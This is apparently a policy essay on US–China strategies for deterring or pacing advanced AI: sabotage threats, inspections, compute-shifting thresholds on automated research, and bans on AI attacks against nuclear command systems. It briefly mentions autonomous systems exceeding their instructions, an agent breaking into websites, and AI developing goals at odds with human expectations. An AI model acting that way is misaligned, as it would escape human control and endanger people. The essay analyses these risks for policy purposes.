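A deterring state that can't see inside a laboratory could demand access first and decide where to draw the line later. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to provide the leverage for getting access. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat itself needs a line that only inspections could monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja can avoid this circularity because they say deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification". Spy agencies and military hackers need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on its data centres, because that is already their job. A state could therefore make its first threat on poor information, against a crudely defined target such as any very large and secretive project. The rival might then accept some inspection to avoid being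 attacked by mistake. Tools such as hardware that reports a chip's location, or AI-assisted inspections of data centres, could later add to the espionage and support more precise lines, including earlier ones that leave more time to respond.

The threatened state might see this as a demand to show its internal records to an enemy. That is a drawback of inspection, but it doesn't mean the reasoning behind inspection is wrong.

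The plan would also give a deterrer a distinct event to respond to, which gradual automation does not. A government can refuse to admit inspectors, or expel them, on a particular day, and both sides will know it. A deterrer that tied its threat to refusal wouldn't need to specify how much automation is too much. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they treat a rival that rejects demands for transparency as having revealed its intentions.

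Inspectors who got in would still need to know what to look for. METR's November assessment left a wide range of possible speed-ups even though Anthropic had invited the evaluators. Inspections would also have to run both ways, which would open American laboratories' research to people working for Beijing. The tools aren't ready either, and IFP wants an American consortium to develop prototypes, set up test sites and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Senior US officials doubted in September 2026 that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

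### A threshold with a milder consequence

IFP's August 2026 plan keeps thresholds for automated research but drops the sabotage. It would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work. The company could use them to spread existing AI to more users and build new applications, or to do research that makes further automation safer, including work on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

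Suppose a laboratory moves half of its computing power for automated research to serving customers. It can then run half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. If progress in methods grows with the square root of each, as Cotra assumes, methods improve half as fast. The laboratory keeps its models, staff and income, and it can return the computing power to research if the alarm proves false.

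A rough threshold is much easier to accept when governments can set it early, revise it as measurements improve, and move more resources as automation advances. IFP also hopes that people who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible might still agree on a threshold, because those who think one is impossible would expect never to reach that threshold.

IFP doesn't specify a threshold. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for AI evaluation, to draft guidelines on unacceptable risk and the required level of human oversight. Passing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of moving resources, and IFP isn't asking anyone to commit to the guidelines yet. It thinks they would mainly be useful for getting government and industry to plan for explosive progress in advance. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote the plan, say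 in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

The plan also works best in the United States, where deterrence isn't needed because Washington can enforce rules on companies through the courts. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside American companies. Washington can't do either in China, and IFP warns that limits on American companies alone might put them at a disadvantage, so it wants the two governments to develop joint guidelines through their AI dialogue. The Center for American Progress similarly proposes that the dialogue define the "genuine security threat" that would lead both sides to pace frontier AI.

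Joint guidelines could still help a deterrer, because they would give the threatened state something acceptable to do. Moving computers to hospitals and software firms is a far smaller sacrifice than halting AI development. But the rival would have to confirm the move, and a chip serving customers looks the same from outside as one running experiments. IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, so Beijing might reasonably wonder whether the guidelines were a shared safety measure or a way to keep it behind.

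### Lines on acts

Other proposals would forbid particular uses of AI and leave research alone. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations from a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises them. Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and further protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

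The objection from gradualness mostly doesn't apply to these lines. An intrusion into a nuclear command network is a discrete event, whether a programmer wrote the code with autocomplete or a thousand agents wrote it overnight. Neither country has to give up a coding tool. There is also a similar precedent from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

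The details of Jiang's proposal bring back some of the difficulty. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. An officer who approves every attack that a machine recommends may be no more in control than an engineer who approves code changes she hasn't read. The source of an attack could also be unclear, since an autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions. Jiang proposes a military hotline for such cases, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023.

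The larger weakness is that a line on attacking the arsenal comes too late for MAIM's purpose, which is to stop a rival before it has a system that could disable a nuclear arsenal. The line permits the rival to build that system and forbids only its use. If the rival then has the overwhelming advantage that MAIM is meant to prevent, the other side may have nothing left to threaten it with. Lines on acts can reduce the risk of accidental war in the meantime, but they can replace MAIM only if automated research doesn't lead to such an advantage.

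The official dialogue has so far focused more on acts and accidents. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Switzerland in 2024, and Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held new talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both countries after that week's summit, saying they would exchange views on "risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents. They would still have to agree on what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger could be an agent breaking into websites in either country. A vague threshold does little harm here, because crossing it would only lead to a phone call between the two governments.

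The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither the September statements nor these remarks mention automated research.

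American analysts disagree about whether the dialogue should go further. Chris McGuire, a former official, has proposed agreements that would place some limits on AI development in both countries. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat talks about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. Zhang and Du, in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), argue that the two countries can cooperate on containing cyber incidents without trusting each other or slowing down.

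Chinese institutions are nevertheless discussing the subject in public. Jacquesthibs reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a warning in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival, though the article didn't call for slowing down. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which a ban on attacking nuclear command systems wouldn't prevent.
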